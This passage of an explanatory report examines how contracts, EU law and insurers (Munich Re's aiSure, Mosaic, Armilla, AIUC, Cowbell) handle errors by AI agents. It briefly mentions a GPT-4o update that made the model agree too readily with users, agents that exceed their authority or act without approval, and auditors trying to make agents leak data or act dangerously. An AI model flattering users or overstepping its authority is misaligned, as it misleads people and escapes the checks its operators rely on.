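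Daily tests can only reveal a change to the model after it has happened. A contract can require the supplier to keep the tested version available for a stated period, give notice before withdrawing it, and let the client test the replacement first. The supplier can keep these promises much more easily than a promise of accuracy, because it decides when to change the model.

### Paying only for resolved cases

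Some suppliers of customer-service agents tie their fees to results. In 2025, Intercom charged $0.99 for each conversation that its agent, Fin, resolved. It counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or left without asking for more help. It also advertised a money-back guarantee of up to $1 million.

This arrangement gives the supplier a reason to make the agent more useful, and the client pays nothing when the agent hands a customer over to staff. But a customer who leaves may have given up or believed a wrong answer. Suppose Fin counts 600 of 1,000 conversations as resolved, but 60 of those 600 customers received wrong information. The client has paid $594 for 540 correct resolutions, or $1.10 each. If each mistake costs $50 to fix, the mistakes cost another $3,000, about five times the fee.

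A refund of the fees would cover only a small part of that loss. A client could instead ask the supplier to count a case as resolved only if the customer doesn't return with the same problem within, say, 14 days. The two sides could also check a random sample of resolved cases and deduct the share that were wrong. Either change would tie the price more closely to the result the client wants, but the supplier would probably charge more per case.

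### Checking answers against written rules

AWS's automated reasoning checks, generally available since August 2025, compare an AI system's answers with a written policy. Software based on language models first translates the policy into logical rules, which the client can review. It then translates each answer into the same logical terms. A solver, a program that works out exactly what follows from a set of rules, determines whether the answer agrees with the policy.

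For example, an airline's policy might require passengers to request a bereavement discount before they travel. If a chatbot tells a passenger to apply afterwards, the solver can show that the answer contradicts the policy.

AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" for a tool that checks a chatbot's answers against a written policy. This figure measures how accurately the tool checks answers, not how often the chatbot is right. It is also a maximum, while a guarantee needs a minimum. The tool's solver applies logic exactly, but the language model that translates the policy and the answer for the solver can make mistakes.

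Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of which contradict the policy, and the check misjudges 1% of both good and bad answers. The check would let through 1 bad answer and block 9 good ones, so about 0.1% of the accepted answers would contradict the policy, down from 10% without the check. But if the policy doesn't cover the subject of 400 of the answers, the check can't confirm those, and the client needs another safeguard for them. The check also can't detect a mistake in the policy itself.

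### Air Canada and Deloitte

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying the ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied later. Air Canada refused, because another page on its site said the discount did not apply after travel.

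In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, for inaccurate information from its chatbot. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed, finding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

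The case concerned a small claim, and its reasoning doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may have used scripted answers, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to a learned system. Under Intercom's definition, the conversation would probably have counted as resolved, since Moffatt got an answer and acted on it.

The Australian government paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for a report on the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the report was published in 2025, an academic noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used an OpenAI language model. The government said the report's recommendations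 had not changed.

The government could ask Deloitte for a refund because it had bought a finished report, and invented references are an obvious defect in one. If its own staff had used the model to write the report, the government would have had to rely on the model's terms, which disclaim accuracy. A client may therefore get better protection by buying finished work from a company that checks it than by buying the agent, although it will pay for the checking.

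### Duties that contracts cannot remove

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to state in the instructions for use how accurate the systems are and which metrics were used to measure this. High-risk uses include selecting job applicants and assessing people's credit. An agent that answers questions about deliveries would usually fall outside this category.

The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no general minimum. A developer could meet the duty to state an accuracy figure by reporting an agent's average score from single attempts at tasks. That average would hide the difference between the two imaginary agents, so a client should still ask for results from repeated runs.

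The Act, adopted in 2024, originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A client should confirm which date applies to its use before relying on the duty.

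The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects even if they were not negligent. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability to the injured person by contract. They can also be liable for defects introduced later by updates under their control, so an unannounced model change could create a new claim.

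The directive lets people, but not companies, claim for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. If a defective agent deletes a customer's private photographs, the customer may be able to claim from the manufacturer. If the agent pays $400,000 in wrong refunds, the directive does not cover the shop's loss because it is purely financial, and the shop can recover only what its contract allows.

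## Insured performance guarantees

A developer that couldn't afford to pay for its system's mistakes can still promise a level of performance if an insurer covers the payouts. Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, has sold such cover since 2018 and now calls it aiSure. Standard contracts for AI agents disclaim accuracy, so insured guarantees are one of the few ways a client can get a promise of accuracy backed by enough money to pay claims.

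The arrangement usually involves two contracts. The developer promises the client that the system will meet a measured target, and agrees to pay if it doesn't. The developer also buys a policy from Munich Re that reimburses those payments. Because the policy belongs to the developer, a client should ask whether the insurer would pay the client directly if the developer went bankrupt. Munich Re also insures companies against errors by systems they built themselves, such as one that performs a car manufacturer's final quality check.

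### How the insurer sets the terms

Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* gives the example of a developer who guarantees that a model will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. The natural way to test this guarantee is on the client's own transactions, once the client knows which were fraudulent.

Suppose the client has 2,000 fraudulent payments in a year, worth $150 each, so the guarantee allows the model to miss 20. If it misses 50, the policy could pay for all 50 ($7,500) or only for the 30 above the limit ($4,500). Munich Re describes a payout equal to the losses incurred. But cover for US mortgage lenders targets only "excess" defaults caused by model errors, according to a Financial Times report summarised on the page for Munich Re's *Generating content with AI*. The contract should also limit false alarms, because otherwise a model could meet the guarantee by blocking every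 payment.

Before offering cover, the insurer examines the system. *Insuring AI*, by the Munich Re underwriter Prosiegel, divides this work into a review of the process and a review of the performance data. The first covers the business problem, data preparation, training, and how the developer monitors and updates the model. The second covers stress tests and how much performance varies over time and between groups of cases. A model that is right 96% of the time every month is a better risk than one that averages 96% but sometimes drops to 90%. The insurer uses past performance to estimate how likely the model is to miss the target. The premium depends on the model's quality and stability, according to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

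Systems that generate text are harder to insure. Munich Re wants the guarantee limited to a single task, with a defined range of inputs, a clear definition of a false answer, and a test set that represents those inputs. If the product relies on another company's model and that model gets worse, Munich Re may pause the guarantee or change the threshold or the fee. A pause could leave the client without the guarantee just when it needs it, so the client should find out who can pause it and how much notice they must give.

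### Uses and competing products

One customer named on Munich Re's *aiSure* page, MKIII, sells credit unions a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay. The insurance covers losses from prediction errors, drifting data and changes in borrowers' behaviour. With such a model, a lender can count errors only among the loans it made, because nobody learns whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

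Barker, another customer, values luxury goods used as collateral for loans. If a valuation is wrong, Barker pays the difference and Munich Re covers Barker. This promise doesn't need a monthly accuracy test, because each wrong valuation leads to its own payment.

The podcast Data Science Conversations mentions a 100% guarantee for a system that finds faults in solar panels and a 99.9% guarantee for one that detects card fraud. A 100% guarantee can mean that the developer pays for every fault the system misses. If the system misses 1 fault in 200 and each miss costs $1,000, an insurer could cover all the misses for a little over $5 per fault, found or missed. The percentage in an insured guarantee may therefore be a poor guide to how often the system fails.

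In February 2026 Munich Re and the insurer Mosaic launched a joint product for AI developers that covers up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). The payout depends on measured performance, so nobody has to prove that the developer was negligent. Outages, data breaches and negligent deployment fall under other policies.

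Mosaic sets the threshold separately for each risk. Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, gave three examples in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*: detecting 95% of defects, identifying 98% of fraudulent transactions, and valuing a property within 10% of its sale price. The last threshold would also need to include the share of valuations that must be that close. Mosaic requires data comparing the model's past predictions with what happened, so a developer whose new product has no such record may not qualify.

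Armilla, which arranges insurance through the Lloyd's of London market, sells a similar warranty. Armilla's *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs* explains that the warranty compensates the client if a system misses the accuracy, bias or business targets in its contract. Armilla assesses the system, and larger insurers such as Swiss Re back the warranty. MKIII appears as a customer here too. Armilla also sells liability policies, whose limit rose to $25 million in January 2026, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

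### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a system is right 96% of the time, the developer promises 95%, and the two sides check 1,000 random cases a month. The measured accuracy will vary with a standard deviation of:

√(0.96 × 0.04 / 1,000) ≈ 0.62 percentage points

The promised level is 1.6 standard deviations below the true accuracy, so chance alone will push the result below it in about 5% of months. Over a year, the developer has about a 46% chance of at least one breach even though nothing is wrong with the system. If each breach costs $100,000, they will cost about $60,000 a year on average, and the client will probably pay for them through a higher price.

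The developer can lower the threshold, or the two sides can check more cases. The table shows what each change does for a system that is working normally and for one whose accuracy has fallen to 94%.

| Promised accuracy | Cases checked each month | Chance of a payout at 96% true accuracy | Chance of a payout at 94% true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 250 | 20% | 74% |
| 95% | 1,000 | 5% | 90% |
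| 94% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 47% |
| 95% | 4,000 | 0.1% | Over 99% |

Lowering the threshold to 94% almost eliminates chance breaches, so the insurer can charge less, but the promise is also worth less to the client. If accuracy fell from 96% to 94%, errors would rise by half, yet the client would receive a payout in fewer than half of the months. A client with 50,000 cases a month would face 1,000 extra errors each month, often without compensation.

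Checking 4,000 cases prevents chance breaches just as well and makes the promise more useful, because a real decline almost always triggers a payout. But if each case takes two minutes, checking takes 133 hours a month instead of 33. The extra time matters much less when the right answer becomes known anyway, as it does when a house sells or a customer disputes a card payment, because the client can then count every case.

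Settling once a year on all 12,000 cases also gives a larger sample. This greatly reduces the effect of chance, but it can hide a bad month. If the system is right 96% of the time for eleven months and 90% in the twelfth, it averages 95.5% for the year, and the client receives nothing for the bad month.

If a developer guarantees 95% accuracy each month, a system whose true accuracy is exactly 95% will still fall short by chance in nearly half of all months with 1,000 cases. The developer therefore has good reason to promise a lower accuracy than it has measured. The client should ask for the measured accuracy too, because the gap between the two figures shows how far performance can fall before the client is likely to be paid.

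### What makes these errors insurable

Leung and colleagues use six criteria for an insurable risk. Losses should happen by chance, and the insurer should be able to estimate how often they occur and how much they cost. Losses should also be independent of each other, and the largest possible loss should be limited. The premium must be acceptable to both sides, and the insured should not cause losses on purpose.

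A fraud detector can meet these criteria well. If it handles a million transactions a year and gets 1% wrong, the insurer should expect 10,000 errors. If the errors are independent, the total will usually be within about 200 of that. Munich Re considers its cover suited to frequent, small losses like these. The client can also measure the outcome, because victims of card fraud usually complain.

The calculation depends on a stable population of cases. House-valuation systems lost more than $300 million because they failed to adjust when prices dropped, according to the Data Science Conversations podcast. In a falling market, a system's valuations can all be too high at once, and so can those of other lenders' systems. Leung and colleagues judge that model drift meets all six criteria, including independence. This is reasonable when each client's data change for separate reasons, but it seems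 too generous for a housing slump or a recession.

Errors can also repeat when the population is stable. Munich Re points out that an AI system will keep making the same mistake until somebody finds and corrects it. An insurer can limit its losses by requiring regular reports and capping the payout under each guarantee. Leung and colleagues identify both as features of aiSure.

Disputes over the right answer are another obstacle. A sale price is hard to dispute, but two experts may disagree about whether a hospital summary contains a severe hallucination. In the threshold example, true accuracy was only one percentage point above the promised level, so if reviewers disagree about 2% of cases, the choice of reviewer could determine whether the insurer pays. The parties should therefore agree in advance on who labels the cases and who settles disagreements.

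### One model failing for many clients

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it has a more than 99% chance of paying no more than $18 million in a given year. If all the clients rely on one model that fails for everybody once in a hundred years, the insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year, but it owes $1 billion in the year the model fails. Few insurers could hold that much in reserve for a product that brings in little more than $10 million a year.

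This is a serious concern in the real market because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the models that businesses build on, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents, led the report with contributors from insurers, universities and AI developers. One shared fault the report describes came from a 2025 OpenAI update that made GPT-4o agree too readily with its users. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later.

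*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025), written by researchers at Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB, found substantial correlations between different models' errors, particularly when the models shared an algorithm, training data or an underlying foundation model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their accuracy. An insurer therefore can't assume that its clients' models will fail independently just because they come from different suppliers.

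Many developers reduce the danger by keeping a backup model from another supplier, which helps with an outage but not with errors that nobody has noticed. Suppliers also run several types of model, which may fail in different ways.

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude, for now, losses from failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations. If a client's agent depends on such a model, this could exclude a large share of the errors the client wants to insure. The exclusion is also difficult to apply, because without detailed logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model hallucinated or the developer set up the product badly. The client and the insurer could therefore argue about the cause of every large claim.

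### AI exclusions and policies for agents

Many businesses have assumed that their ordinary insurance covers AI mistakes. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies that don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent coverage. Such a policy may pay, but the client can't be sure until they make a claim.

Insurers have begun to remove this cover. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard clauses to exclude harm arising from generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, filed a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. State regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms insurers have submitted.

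*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found that AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most clients had not checked their cover. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, said in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers were removing AI cover from policies faster than they were adding it.

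Several companies now sell policies for AI agents specifically. Cowbell launched one for small and medium-sized US businesses in November 2026, which Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, describes. It can pay when an agent:

- exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval
- exposes private data
- produces inaccurate or unsafe output
- drifts, behaves erratically or falls victim to manipulation

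The policy covers some of the business's own losses as well as claims by other people. In one of Cowbell's examples, an agent misreads which invoices staff have approved and pays some of them twice, and a supplier goes bankrupt before returning the money. The shop in the last section, whose agent refunded $400,000 by mistake, might recover its loss under such a policy.

These policies cover losses from a particular incident, while aiSure's guarantees cover failure to meet a performance target. A business may need both, because an agent could make one disastrous payment while meeting its accuracy target for the month, or miss the target without causing any single large loss.

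AIUC sells insurance policies for AI agents, with limits of up to $50 million, and ties them to a standard called AIUC-1. Goldman (2025) explains in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that auditors try to make an agent fail, invent information, leak data or act dangerously. The price of the policy then depends on how safe the agent proves to be. An agent must meet set benchmarks in quarterly tests to keep its certificate.

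Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other AI standards and frameworks, which require or recommend reliability tests but don't set a passing score. The comparison comes from AIUC, and the report's other contributors took no position on whether AIUC-1 is better. AIUC-1's quarterly tests are a clear advantage because models change so often, but a client should ask how closely the test tasks match its own.

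Buying a policy also creates duties. In *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, warns that an insurer may treat statements in an application as binding promises and use them to deny a claim. A business that states that a person approves every refund over $500 could lose its cover if staff stop doing this during a busy month. Halbreich also says that when a model gets worse slowly, it may be unclear when the claim began and therefore which year's policy should pay.

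### Does insurance make AI more reliable?

AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, argues that insurance gives developers a financial reason to reduce risk, as car insurance does by costing less for cars with airbags. Munich Re's head of AI insurance similarly calls premiums a form of "soft regulation" that signals a model's quality. The argument is plausible because insurers, unlike most auditors, lose money if they misjudge a system.

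If the developer discloses the premium, it could also help the client judge the risk. An insurer that charges $20,000 a year for $1 million of cover presumably expects to pay out less than that per year on average. The premium therefore gives the client a risk estimate from an outsider with money at stake, although a low premium may reflect a low performance threshold or a long list of exclusions as well as a good system.

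Insurance has accompanied large safety improvements in other fields. From the 1980s, malpractice insurers shared their claims records with US anaesthetists, who used them to develop safer practices. Doctors who adopted these practices paid 15–25% less for insurance. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues report that experts widely credit the programme as a major cause, but the fall alone doesn't show how much insurance contributed. The programme also depended on insurers pooling their data, which competing AI insurers have little incentive to do. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits.

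There is also a risk that clients will rely on insurance instead of testing. Munich Re tells developers that a guarantee can shorten the sales process, asking "why perform lengthy POCs when the outcome is insured?" (A POC, or proof of concept, is a trial at the client.) Skipping a long trial may be reasonable for a card-fraud system with full compensation, but it would be a mistake for a hospital, because an insurer's examination of data from other hospitals can't replace local validation.

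Insurance can also reduce a developer's incentive to fix problems, since the insurer pays for them. Higher premiums at renewal would help, as would making the developer bear a share of each loss, but a client rarely sees those policy terms.

Claims records would help settle the argument, but no insurer has published them for these products. Leung and colleagues found no public data on how often customers claim or how much insurers pay, even for aiSure, which has the longest history. Bertram told The Royal Gazette that there is claims experience with this type of cover, but gave no figures. A client therefore can't check how often guaranteed systems have missed their targets, whether insurers paid promptly, or whether insured systems improved.

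Public incident reports are a poor guide to losses from model drift, because a model that slowly approves more bad loans will probably never make the news. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 AI incidents that found none caused by drift, although seven of the insurance products they examined cover it.

A payout also goes only to the people named in the contract. The credit union can receive compensation if MKIII's model wrongly predicts that a borrower will repay, but an applicant who is refused a loan because the model wrongly predicts default gets nothing from the guarantee. Munich Re also backs a performance guarantee for SeismicAI, whose system warns schools and hospitals of earthquakes. The guarantee can pay money if a warning fails to arrive, but people will already have lost the seconds they needed to take cover.
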